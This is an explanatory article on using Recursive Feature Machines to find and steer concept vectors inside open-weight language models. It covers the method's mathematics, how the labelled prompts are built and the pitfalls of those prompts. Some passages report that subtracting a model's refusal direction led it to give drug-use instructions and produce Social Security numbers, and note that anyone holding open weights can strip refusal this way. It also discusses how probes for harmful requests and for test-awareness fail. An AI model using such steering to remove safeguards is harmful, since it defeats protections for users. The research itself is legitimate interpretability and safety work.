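# Extracting and steering the internal concepts of AI models with Recursive Feature Machines

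## What was reported in February 2026 and the ideas behind it

A Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) is a machine-learning algorithm that learns from labelled examples which patterns in its input matter most for a prediction. On 19 February 2026 the journal *Science* published "Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models", in which Daniel Beaglehole and Mikhail Belkin of the University of California San Diego, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan of MIT and Enric Boix-Adserà of the University of Pennsylvania applied RFMs to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They searched inside a model for the pattern of activity that represents a chosen concept, such as a fear of marriage or the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Adding that pattern to the model's activity while it wrote made the concept stronger in the text, and subtracting it made the concept weaker.

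MIT News's *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes how the team strengthened the concept "conspiracy theorist" in a large model that takes images as well as text, then asked it about the "Blue Marble" photograph of Earth taken from Apollo 17. The model answered in the tone of a conspiracy theorist. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that one steered model attributed a satellite image of Earth to a NASA plot to hide that the planet is flat, and one called the COVID vaccine poisonous. When the team weakened the concept of refusal, a model gave instructions for using cocaine and produced Social Security numbers, though it is unclear whether the numbers were real. Steering also improved the translation of programs from Python into C++, and the researchers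 could use the technique to identify hallucinations, the false statements that models present as facts. The team worked with 512 concepts in all, and the method worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English.

On a single Nvidia A100, a graphics processor common in data centres, the researchers needed fewer than 500 training examples and less than a minute to find the patterns for a concept and steer with them. The search has to be repeated for each new concept, with new examples, and for each new model. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, the first preprint of the study, also note that the right strength for the push varies by concept and model, so that has to be found too.

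### Tokens, blocks and activations

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers called blocks. In each block, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens' lists to each token's list, and a small neural network then updates each list separately. The smallest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family has 32 blocks and 8 billion parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. After the last block, a readout layer converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

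Beaglehole and colleagues write this compactly. With $X$ for the tokens of the prompt and $L$ for the number of layers,

$$A_1(X) = E(X), \qquad A_\ell(X) = B_\ell(A_{\ell-1}(X)) \ \text{ for } \ell = 2, \dots, L, \qquad f(X) = R(A_L(X)).$$

Here $E$ is the step that replaces tokens with numbers, $B_\ell$ is a block and $R$ is the readout. Each $A_\ell(X)$ is a table with one row per token. In this method, an activation is one row of that table, which lists the numbers the model has computed for one token at the output of one block. In GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, each row holds 1,600 numbers.

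Activations exist only while the model runs and differ for every prompt, but the weights stay the same. Steering changes the activations during a run without changing the weights, so the model returns to its usual behaviour as soon as the operator stops steering.

### Concepts as directions

We can treat a list of 1,600 numbers as a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, but such a space is impossible to picture. If a model's activations had only two numbers each, we could draw each activation as a dot on a sheet of paper. Suppose we give this model a hundred prompts that ask for a conspiracy theorist's opinion and a hundred that ask for an opinion without mentioning a conspiracy theorist. If the conspiracy dots lie mostly up and to the right of the others, an arrow from the middle of the other dots to the middle of the conspiracy dots is a candidate for the concept "conspiracy theorist".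 The distance of a new dot along the arrow roughly measures how much of the concept is present. Pushing a dot along the arrow should make the model write more like a conspiracy theorist, and pushing it the other way should have the opposite effect.

Researchers call such an arrow a concept vector, and they compute a separate one for each block. The simplest kind, the difference in means, is an arrow between the middles of two clouds. An RFM computes its arrow less directly, but the result has the same form and the same two uses.

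The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that real models resemble this drawing. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe it as the hypothesis that neural networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in their activation spaces. The idea draws heavily on a 2013 finding about word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language models assigned to single words. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if the space contained a direction for gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that such regularities did not always hold. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

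A space of 1,600 dimensions has only 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably deals with far more concepts than that. The usual explanation is that the directions only need to be almost perpendicular. A space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of such directions, and a push along one barely disturbs the rest. Templeton and colleagues call this the superposition hypothesis. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) supports this idea mathematically by showing that even if concepts must be both stored and read out linearly, the number that fits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

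Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version is false. For example, language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. The weak version is hard to refute, because failing to find a direction for one concept doesn't show that other concepts lack one. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim is testable only when it specifies the model, the place inside the model, the definition of the feature and the data. An RFM study can meet this requirement fairly easily, because it learns a separate vector for each concept, model and block and does not require every concept to be linear.

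Whether probes find a linear representation can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers fitted probes, small predictors that tell from activations whether something is present. Probes for black against white stones were right only 62 to 75% of the time, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%, showing that the information had been there in linear form.

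Even if a probe can measure a concept along some direction, adding that direction may not change the model's output. A mathematical result from 2024 connects measuring a concept to changing it, but Lee and colleagues stress that it covers only a model's last layer. Beaglehole and colleagues add their vectors throughout the model's layers, so the evidence for their method has to come from experiments.

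### Searching with and without labels

If concepts are directions, somebody still has to find them. One family of methods does so without labels. Its best-known member is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of ingredients chosen from a very large stock. Templeton and colleagues, working at the AI company Anthropic, trained three of them on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. In simplified form, a sparse autoencoder approximates an activation $x$ as

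$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature and each $f_i$, which is never negative, is the strength of that feature on the token at hand. Training penalises poor reconstructions and also penalises the use of many features at once. The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features, yet on an average token fewer than 300 of them were active.

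A feature found this way is identified only by a number. To learn what it stands for, a person or another model has to read the passages that activate it most strongly and propose a description. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers increased it, Claude's answers shifted towards the bridge. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning that they didn't respond to anything in a sample of ten million tokens, but that still leaves almost 12 million to describe. Templeton and colleagues say that their set of features is incomplete, so someone who wants the direction for a particular concept may search all of it and find nothing suitable.

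In supervised methods, the researcher chooses a concept, collects prompts that contain it and prompts that do not, and trains a predictor to tell the resulting activations apart. The researcher then extracts the concept vector from the trained predictor. For "conspiracy theorist", according to MIT News, the training material was 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 that were not. Radhakrishnan compares the unsupervised approach to fishing for a single species with a big net, then having to search a large catch for the right fish. He says his own team goes in "with bait for the right species of fish".

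The comparison is fair for his purpose of locating a concept that one can already name. But an autoencoder can also find concepts that nobody thought to look for, while a supervised search finds only what a person has asked about. Once an autoencoder is trained, its features can be used for every later question about that model. A supervised search will also return a direction for any set of labels, even badly chosen ones, so much of the work falls to whoever writes the examples.

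Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. In some of the methods they found, the researcher scores what the model writes and adjusts the activations until the score improves. RFM extraction instead compares the activations that different inputs produce, so it belongs with the methods that Wehner and colleagues call input reading.

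### From word pairs to the *Science* paper

Two lines of research meet in the 2026 study, one about pushing on activations and one about how neural networks learn.

Researchers have tried to control language models through their activations since at least 2020, when the Plug-and-Play Language Model used a separate classifier to adjust them. By 2022 researchers were extracting steering vectors, but each one required its own optimisation. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, steered a model without this optimisation. They ran the model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference to the model's activations as it continued a new text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered one wrote "you are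 so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

Two months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave the wider field its name in *Representation Engineering*. They argued for studying a network from the top down, through the patterns of activity that go with whole concepts, whereas a lot of earlier work had tried to trace individual neurons and their connections. They divided the field into reading and control, and tried both on honesty, power-seeking, emotion and other concepts relevant to safety. Their methods raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points over the model's baseline on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. So adding a vector to activations was already an established technique when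 the RFM group turned to language models, and the group contributed a different way of finding the vector.

RFMs came out of an attempt to explain learning in general. The algorithm first appeared in a December 2022 preprint, *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, and *Science* published a version of it in March 2024. UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn* (2024) described the work as a formula for what networks pick out of their data, and gave the example of a network that learns to tell whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. The network comes to depend on the upper part of the face and to disregard the hair and chin. The formula, the average gradient outer product, measures which changes to the input would most alter the prediction. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole, Belkin and their co-author Parthe Pandit showed that one can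 also compute it for other kinds of predictor, including older ones that do not learn features on their own, and use it to make them learn features. Repeating that step produces an RFM.

In February 2025 Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà, Radhakrishnan and Belkin joined the two lines of work in *Aggregate and conquer*. The title refers to combining predictors from many layers. Much of the preprint covers detection, using Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and a Gemma model of 9 billion on seven benchmarks for hallucinations, harmful or toxic content and untruthful statements. Its steering examples include human and programming languages, Shakespearean English, dishonesty, and combinations of two concepts. Beaglehole and colleagues reported that as few as 64 labelled prompts could be enough for a concept. UC San Diego's account of that version, *Steering AI*, presented the work chiefly as a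 more precise way to control hallucinated, harmful and toxic output.

A revision in May 2025 gave the paper the title that *Science* later used. It also replaced the scattered steering examples with a systematic set of 512 concepts and added tests on a 90-billion-parameter Llama model that handles images. The word "universal" in the new title reflects that wider scope, and the February 2025 experiments alone would not have supported it. By publication, the tested models also included DeepSeek, and the researchers reported that newer and larger models "were more steerable".

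Radhakrishnan's group also released a follow-up in February 2026, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026). They call existing extraction and steering methods, including the *Science* procedure, "incredibly brittle" and propose choosing tokens, labels and blocks differently.

### Why the method needs open weights

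Every step described so far requires access to a model's internals. Researchers must record activations at each block to extract a concept vector, and write altered activations back while the model is running to steer it. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this with a model whose weights are public. Customers of a closed commercial model can normally only send and receive text, so they cannot read or change its activations. The team therefore tested open models such as Llama and DeepSeek and, as UC San Diego reports, could not test closed ones such as Claude. The university's 2025 account mentions Gemini and ChatGPT as examples of what the technique might control, but the experiments behind it did not involve steering either one.

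The researchers believe that the method would work on any open model, perhaps including ones small enough for a laptop. Outsiders can only infer whether it would work as well on the leading closed models, but the developers of those models can test it directly. Templeton and colleagues recorded activations inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and steered the model with the features they found, and Anthropic could run a supervised search on the same activations. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can look for the direction that represents refusal and subtract it, and the developer can't stop them.

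## Writing the examples that define a concept

An RFM learns a concept only from labelled prompts. "Fear of marriage" is defined by whatever separates the prompts labelled 1 (present) from those labelled 0 (absent), so a badly written list of prompts can produce a vector for the wrong thing.

### The 512-concept benchmark

The 512 concepts in the *Science* study fall into five classes of roughly 100 each. The team had OpenAI's GPT-4o propose the concepts and the training data. MIT News gives examples from each class: fears (marriage, insects, buttons), experts (social influencer, medievalist), moods (boastful, detachedly amused), places (Boston, Kuala Lumpur) and personas (Ada Lovelace, Neil deGrasse Tyson). The places class covers "topophiles", people who love a particular location, so the Boston concept represents a fan of Boston rather than the city itself.

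Nearly everything on the list is a kind of person or a state of mind that a model can act out, so the examples are simple to construct. Davarmanesh and colleagues, who reused the study's training data, describe the method for "fear of marriage". It puts each of 400 general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness" and "Truth is objective", into a prompt that asks for the model's thoughts on it. Half of the prompts begin with an extra sentence: "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." Those 200 prompts are labeled 1 and the other 200 are labeled 0.

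The statements have nothing to do with marriage. But attention carries information from the added sentence to the tokens that follow it, so the activations at the end of the prompt depend on whether the sentence was there. Every prompt ends with the same few markers that open the model's reply. The researchers record the activation at one of these markers, so the token is identical in both groups and any difference in activation has to come from the text before it.

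Making examples this way takes little work. The same kind of general statement works for any concept, so adding a concept requires writing only one new sentence. Nobody has to read the prompts to label them.

The weakness of this label is that it shows only whether the sentence was added, not whether it had any effect. Davarmanesh and colleagues describe asking a model to play someone afraid of snakes, then asking either what its greatest fear is or what colour the sky is. The role matters a great deal for the first question and hardly at all for the second, but both prompts get the label 1. More data doesn't solve this. When they tripled the set to 1,200 statements and kept the yes-or-no labels, the average steering score rose from 83.0% to 83.4% on one 70-billion-parameter Llama model and fell from 74.7% to 72.1% on another. To address this, they grade the labels by how much attention the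 model pays to the added sentence.

### Encyclopedia sentences, half-finished translations and star ratings

In the February 2025 version, Beaglehole and colleagues designed the examples separately for each task. To distinguish Isaac Newton, the physicist, from Cam Newton, the American football player, they took sentences from the two men's Wikipedia articles. Each prompt consisted of the question "Is the following fact about Isaac Newton?" followed by one sentence. They gave the label 1 to a sentence about the laws of motion and 0 to one about passing records for first-year players.

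The question is the same in both groups, so it can't reveal the label the way the added sentence about marriage can. Only the content of the sentences differs. Beaglehole and colleagues found that real text of this kind sometimes worked better than synthetic examples. They also used Wikipedia to separate the concepts "river" and "bank".

For languages, they gave the model the first half of a translation and asked it to complete the rest. To find a vector for JavaScript, for example, they gave it a program in Python, followed by half of the same program in JavaScript (label 1) or in Python again (label 0). The instruction also named the language to translate into. The prompt stops in the middle of code that the model would have to continue, which presumably produces the activity involved in writing JavaScript, not just reading about it. They used the same template for Spanish, Mandarin, Shakespearean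 English and poetry.

Some concepts come in degrees. Beaglehole and colleagues gave the model Amazon reviews of household appliances, asked it for a rating out of 5, and used the customer's actual rating as the label. An RFM can learn from these ratings directly because it fits a predictor whose output can be any number. The difference in means compares the averages of exactly two groups, so a researcher would have to split the reviews into good and bad, losing the difference between a lukewarm review and a furious one.

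### How many examples a concept needs

The number of examples used to define a concept varies widely. The February 2025 preprint used as few as 64 prompts, but its poetry vector came from 100 pairs of plain and poetic sentences, and its programming vectors used 300 coding problems for training and testing. The *Science* study used fewer than 500 prompts per concept, including 200 for "conspiracy theorist" and 400 for each concept in the data that Davarmanesh and colleagues reused.

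Later work by the same team stays in this range. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) used 200 labelled prompts for nine of their eleven tasks, 180 for another and 50 for the last, always split equally between the two groups. They point out that such examples take less work to produce than those for fine-tuning, which trains a model further on sample answers, because each prompt needs only a label instead of a full answer.

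Detecting hallucinations took far more examples. Beaglehole and colleagues trained on 3,997 examples from one benchmark, HaluEval, and 7,000 from another, FAVA. For a third benchmark, which sorts questions likely to cause hallucinations into six types, they trained on 300. These figures partly reflect how much data was available, since the 3,997 are the first half of HaluEval's question-and-answer set. But hallucination is probably also a harder concept to teach. The examples have no added sentence marking an answer as made up, so they have to cover many subjects before the predictor can separate invention from the other ways the examples differ.

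Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much each extra example contributes. Noël placed the same tasks inside wording that suggested the model was either being tested or in ordinary use, and took the difference in means as the concept's direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The direction from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set, so the remaining tasks added almost nothing. In another group's examples, where the surface form changed from item to item, the direction from one item had a cosine of only 0.138 with the full-set direction. Noël didn't test RFMs, but the result could explain why a few hundred prompts are enough for "fear of marriage", because the same sentence creates the contrast every time.

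The examples don't need to come in matched pairs either. One older method requires pairs because it subtracts the activation of each negative example from that of its positive partner, then looks for the main direction among the differences. When Beaglehole and colleagues compared their method with one of this type on unbalanced data, they had to repeat examples from the smaller group until the numbers matched. An RFM needs only a list of activations with a label for each, so it can use ordinary text, where a sentence about Cam Newton has no natural counterpart among sentences about the laws of motion.

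Pairs are still useful because topic and length cancel out when two prompts differ only in the concept. Without pairs, the person writing the examples has to balance topic and length across the two groups, and the algorithm gives no warning if they are unbalanced.

### When the labels match something else

In the "fear of marriage" set, every prompt labelled 1 asks for role-play, contains the word "marriage" and has seven extra words. A predictor could get every label right using any one of these instead of the fear. The extra words also push the rest of the prompt to later positions, and Davarmanesh and colleagues mention position as a possible source of differences unrelated to the concept.

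A vector learned from yes-or-no labels to represent fear of mushrooms may have captured fear in general. When the researchers steered a model with it and asked what form a fear would take if it visited the model in its sleep, the model described a dark snake with glowing eyes. This is consistent with a vector for general fear, but one answer isn't enough to confirm it.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined a dataset in which the true answers came after a model's default instructions and the false ones came after instructions to play a persona who gets facts wrong. A probe could predict the labels perfectly from the instructions alone. The fix was to put both kinds of answer after the same persona instructions. This removes one confound but leaves another, since only the false answers now obey the instructions.

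Vocabulary can mislead a probe in the same way. *False Sense of Security* (2025) took probes trained to recognise malicious requests and tested them on harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these questions.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether probes meant to tell test questions from ordinary requests were responding to format or meaning. The usual training data contrasts exam-style questions with casual chat, so Devbunova had a model rewrite ordinary requests as exam-style questions. The probe classified 94.5% of them as tests, and it recognised none of the test questions written in a conversational style. Length wasn't the cause, because Devbunova had selected chat prompts to match the lengths of the test questions, which had originally been longer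 (a median of 248 characters against 113). Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the layout is the likely cause.

When the training data included both formats for both kinds of prompt, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, and the probe recognised all the conversational test questions. The result on conversational questions may overstate the probe's accuracy, because they came from a single collection of dialogues that was also in its training data. The fall in false alarms on rewritten requests is better evidence that using both formats for each kind of prompt helps.

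Even a well-balanced set of examples can depend too much on one wording. Noël wrote six ways to suggest a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 contrasts. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while those from different wordings had a cosine of only 0.37 (an angle of about 68 degrees), though all were meant to capture the same concept. On a scale where 1 is perfect, adding tasks would raise the reliability of a comparison between models from 0.018 to at most 0.021, while adding wordings could raise it to 0.541. For "fear of marriage", this suggests that 400 prompts would be better divided among ten versions of the added sentence, with 40 statements each, than built from a single version with 400 statements. Noël tested small models and used the difference in means, so the benefit for an RFM may be different.

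### Checks on held-out prompts

The obvious test is to set some prompts aside, train on the rest and see whether the predictor labels the held-out ones correctly. If the held-out prompts use the same added sentence, however, they have the same flaw as the training set, and a predictor that has learned only to spot "Personify someone who" will get a perfect score. The held-out prompts need to break the link between the concept and whatever else goes with it. For "fear of marriage", a suitable set could look like this:

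| Held-out prompt | Correct score | What a wrong score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A reworded request, such as "Answer as a person who dreads getting married" | High | The vector depends on the original wording |
| A request to play someone afraid of buttons | Low | It stands for role-play, or for fear in general |
| A request to play someone who loves being married | Low | It stands for the topic of marriage |
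| A neutral sentence of seven words before the question | Low | It reflects length or position |
| A diary entry by a nervous fiancé, with no request to play a role | High | It responds only to instructions |

If the predictor fails one of these checks, the researcher can add prompts of the same kind, correctly labeled, to the next training set and write new ones for testing. Hsu and colleagues avoid some of this trouble from the start in their programming task. Prompts with the concept ask for a solution in C++ and prompts without it ask for one in Python, so both groups request code in a named language.

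A high score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Noël scored directions built from shuffled labels or chosen at random, and found that a direction with no information about the concept could still recover much of a published result, because the two groups of test prompts differed so much on the surface. If a concept vector scores barely higher than such a direction, the test set is too easy to be evidence of what the vector represents.

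Steering can also rule out some of the mistakes. For example, a vector that reflected only prompt length wouldn't make a model's responses express worry about weddings. But a vector that mixed fear of marriage with a general tendency to play a role might steer well and still raise false alarms when used as a monitor, so the checks on held-out prompts are needed even when steering works.

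## Turning the examples into a concept vector

After someone has written and labelled the prompts, software runs the language model on each one, fits a small predictor to the activations at each block, and computes a direction from each predictor. The calculation is the same at every block and doesn't depend on the results from other blocks, so describing one block is enough.

### One activation per prompt

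The model processes each prompt once, and the software keeps the block's activation for a single token, usually the last or the next to last. The choice of token can determine whether steering works, but it doesn't change the calculation. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, so 400 prompts give 400 such lists. The language model isn't used again in the extraction. Let $a_i$ be the list from prompt $i$, $y_i$ the prompt's label and $n$ the number of prompts.

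With only 400 points in 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training prompts is therefore no evidence that a predictor has found the concept. Beaglehole and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training examples, up to 256, to choose the predictor's settings.

### Fitting a predictor from similarities

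The predictor in an RFM scores a new activation by comparing it with every training example. It measures similarity with the Laplace kernel,

$$K(a, a') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a - a' \rVert}{s}\right),$$

where $\lVert a - a' \rVert$ is the distance between two activations and $s$, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Two identical activations have a similarity of 1. At a distance of $s$ the similarity is 0.37, and at three times that distance it is 0.05. The score is a weighted sum of these similarities:

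$$f(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, K(a, a_i), \qquad \alpha = (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y.$$

The right-hand formula is kernel ridge regression. $K$ is the $n \times n$ table of similarities between training examples, $y$ is the list of labels, $I$ is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. The formula gives all the weights $\alpha_i$ at once, with no gradual training.

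If two training examples have a similarity of 0.5 and labels 1 and 0, the weights without a penalty are 1.33 and −0.67. The first example then scores 1.33 × 1 − 0.67 × 0.5 = 1 and the second scores 0, so the predictor reproduces both labels. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights shrink to 0.75 and −0.25, and the scores become 0.625 and 0.125. The first example still scores higher, but a single odd prompt now has less influence.

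In the February 2025 version, Beaglehole and colleagues tried six bandwidths from 0.2 to 1,000 and five penalties from 0.001 to 10. They left out the constant term that regressions usually include because vectors extracted with it steered worse.

### The average gradient outer product

The fitted predictor can score activations, but a list of 400 weights is not a direction in the model's activation space. To get one, we need to know which changes to an activation would change the score. The gradient $\nabla f(a)$ holds this information. It has one entry for each number in the activation, and the entry gives the rate at which the score rises as that number increases. We can also think of it as an arrow that points in the direction of steepest rise. For the Laplace kernel it is

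$$\nabla f(a) = \frac{1}{s} \sum_{i} \alpha_i \, K(a, a_i) \, \frac{a_i - a}{\lVert a_i - a \rVert}.$$

Each term in the gradient points from $a$ towards a training example if that example's weight is positive, and away from it if the weight is negative. Nearer examples count more than distant ones. When $a$ is a training example, its own term has to be left out, because the kernel has a sharp peak there and its slope is undefined.

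The algorithm computes this gradient at every training example and combines the results in the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(a_i) \, \nabla f(a_i)^\top.$$

The outer product of a gradient with itself is a square table. The entry in row $p$ and column $q$ is the gradient's $p$-th number times its $q$-th. For activations with 4,096 numbers the table has almost 17 million entries, but two numbers are enough to see how it works. Suppose there are three training examples, with gradients (2, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 0). Their outer products are

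$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0.67 \\ 0.67 & 0.33 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 3 in the top left corner shows that the score is very sensitive to the first number, and the 0.33 shows that it is much less sensitive to the second. The positive 0.67 shows that the two numbers tend to move the score in the same direction.

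An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. The top eigenvector is the one it stretches most, and here it is about (0.97, 0.23). For an AGOP, this is the direction along which the squared slope of the score is largest on average. That average is 3.16, out of a total of 3.33 for the two dimensions, so this one direction accounts for about 95% of the predictor's sensitivity. The plain average of the three gradients points almost the same way, along (0.98, 0.20). The eigenvector leans slightly more towards the longest gradient, (2, 1), because squaring gives that gradient extra influence.

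### Reweighting the distances and repeating

So far the predictor has treated every direction in activation space as equally important. That is a poor assumption for a few hundred prompts, because two prompts about the same concept can differ in topic, length and wording, and all of those differences add to the distance between them. An RFM uses the AGOP to correct this. It replaces the ordinary distance in the kernel with

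$$\lVert a - a' \rVert_M = \sqrt{(a - a')^\top M \, (a - a')},$$

and then fits the predictor again. In the first round $M$ is the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. With the matrix from the example, a difference of one unit in the first number counts as a distance of 1.73, and the same difference in the second number counts as 0.58. With a bandwidth of 1, both pairs of activations had a similarity of 0.37 before. Now the pair that differs in the first number has a similarity of 0.18 and the other pair 0.56. Activations that differ mainly in unimportant ways move closer together, so the new predictor tends to give them similar scores.

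The new predictor's gradients give a new AGOP, and the cycle repeats. Each round usually sharpens the previous result. With the new distance, the gradient formula has an extra factor $M$ in front of $a_i - a$, so a direction with little weight in $M$ also gets little weight in the next gradients. Multiplying those gradients by themselves shrinks its share further. If a direction's weight reaches exactly zero, later rounds can't bring it back. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (2024) proves that a simpler, linear version of the algorithm can recover a matrix built from only a few directions by this kind of repeated filtering.

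In the February 2025 version, Beaglehole and colleagues ran eight rounds at each block, or three when the predictor had to sort prompts into six types. Hsu and colleagues, who follow the setup of the *Science* study, instead tune the number of rounds along with the bandwidth and the penalty, and take the vector from the best predictor. The settings that make the best predictor may not give the best steering, but they are much quicker to find, because testing a predictor doesn't require the language model to generate any text.

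### Choosing the sign

After the last round, the top eigenvector of $M$, scaled to length one, becomes the candidate concept vector. Its sign is still undetermined, because if a matrix stretches (0.97, 0.23) without turning it, it does the same to (−0.97, −0.23), and software may return either. For "fear of marriage", steering with one sign would make the model more fearful, and steering with the other would make it less so.

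The AGOP can't settle the matter because squaring removes the sign of every gradient. Suppose two training examples have the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their average is (0, 0), so anyone who averaged gradients would conclude that the predictor has no preferred direction. Their outer products are identical, however, because −1 times −1 is also 1:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

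The AGOP keeps the horizontal direction and loses only whether each gradient pointed left or right. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) describe it as the uncentred covariance of the gradients in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*. "Uncentred" means that the calculation doesn't subtract the average gradient first, so opposite gradients add up instead of cancelling.

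To recover the sign, the researchers project each training activation $a_i$ onto the candidate vector $v$ and compute the Pearson correlation between the projections $v \cdot a_i$ and the prompts' labels. They keep $v$ if the correlation is positive and use $-v$ if it is negative, so that adding the resulting vector moves activations towards those of the prompts labelled 1. This works well when the concept increases steadily along the vector. When the gradients point both ways, the correlation can be close to zero, and the sign is then little better than a random guess.

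### Where the idea comes from

The AGOP was part of a theory of neural networks before anyone used it to steer a language model. A layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$. The product $W^\top W$ shows how strongly the layer amplifies each direction of the input. The 2024 *Science* paper proposed that after training this matrix is proportional to the AGOP of the network, computed with respect to the input of that layer:

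$$W^\top W \propto \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i) \, \nabla f(h_i)^\top,$$

where $h_i$ is the layer's input for example $i$ and $f$ is the rest of the network. In other words, networks learn features by amplifying whatever most affects their output. The researchers called this the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz, an ansatz being an educated guess about the form of an answer.

In the preprint *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole, Pandit and Belkin tested the idea on 127 classification tasks. For the 121 tasks that used tables of data, they trained networks with five hidden layers and compared the two matrices layer by layer. The median correlation was above 0.85. For stubble, neckties, smiles and rosy cheeks in photographs of faces, the correlation at the first layer was higher, between 0.97 and 0.998. The published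 version, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks* (2024), reports that the AGOP also captured the features of convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers, which include today's language models.

The AGOP also revealed unexpected features. One network could tell with 91% accuracy whether a person in a photograph was wearing lipstick, but its AGOP was concentrated on the eyes. When the researchers replaced the lips in every test photograph with those of one person, accuracy fell by less than four percentage points, but when they replaced the eyes, it fell by 27 points, to slightly above chance. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between matrices, since the AGOP correctly predicted which replacement would lower the network's accuracy more.

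Kernel regression doesn't select features on its own. With the Laplace kernel, it averaged 83.8% accuracy on the 121 tables of data, and adding the AGOP to make it an RFM raised this to 85.4%. Neural networks averaged 79.4% and took five hours for the whole set, compared with 40 minutes for the RFM. The RFM's improvement over the plain kernel was generally on the larger datasets. A set of 400 prompts is small, so the reweighting may improve concept vectors less than these results suggest.

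Like neural networks, RFMs can also learn to rely on shortcuts. In another test, the researchers put a small star in the corner of pictures of trucks and aeroplanes. The star's colour gave away which of the two the picture showed, and both a neural network and an RFM came to rely on it. If badly written prompts give an RFM such a shortcut, the extra rounds will only make it rely on the shortcut more.

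The theory behind the ansatz is less settled than the experimental evidence for it. The 2022 preprint proves the ansatz only under restrictive conditions, such as when training starts from zero weights and uses a single example. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole et al., 2024) showed that part of the match follows from how gradient descent changes the weights, with a proof for particular high-dimensional settings. *FACT*, by Boix-Adserà, Mallinar and colleagues, accepts the experimental support but says that the ansatz "lacks a theoretical basis", which makes it hard to know when it will fail. Boix-Adserà and Belkin worked on both *FACT* and the steering study. At the time of the 2024 paper, Belkin told UC San Diego that the mechanism explained "at least some" of how networks attend selectively to their input.

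Concept extraction doesn't depend on the outcome of this debate, because the AGOP used in steering describes the small predictor that the researchers fitted to the activations. Its formula holds for that predictor whether or not Llama learned its features in the same way. The theory gives a reason to expect the vectors to be useful, but only steering and detection experiments can show that they are.

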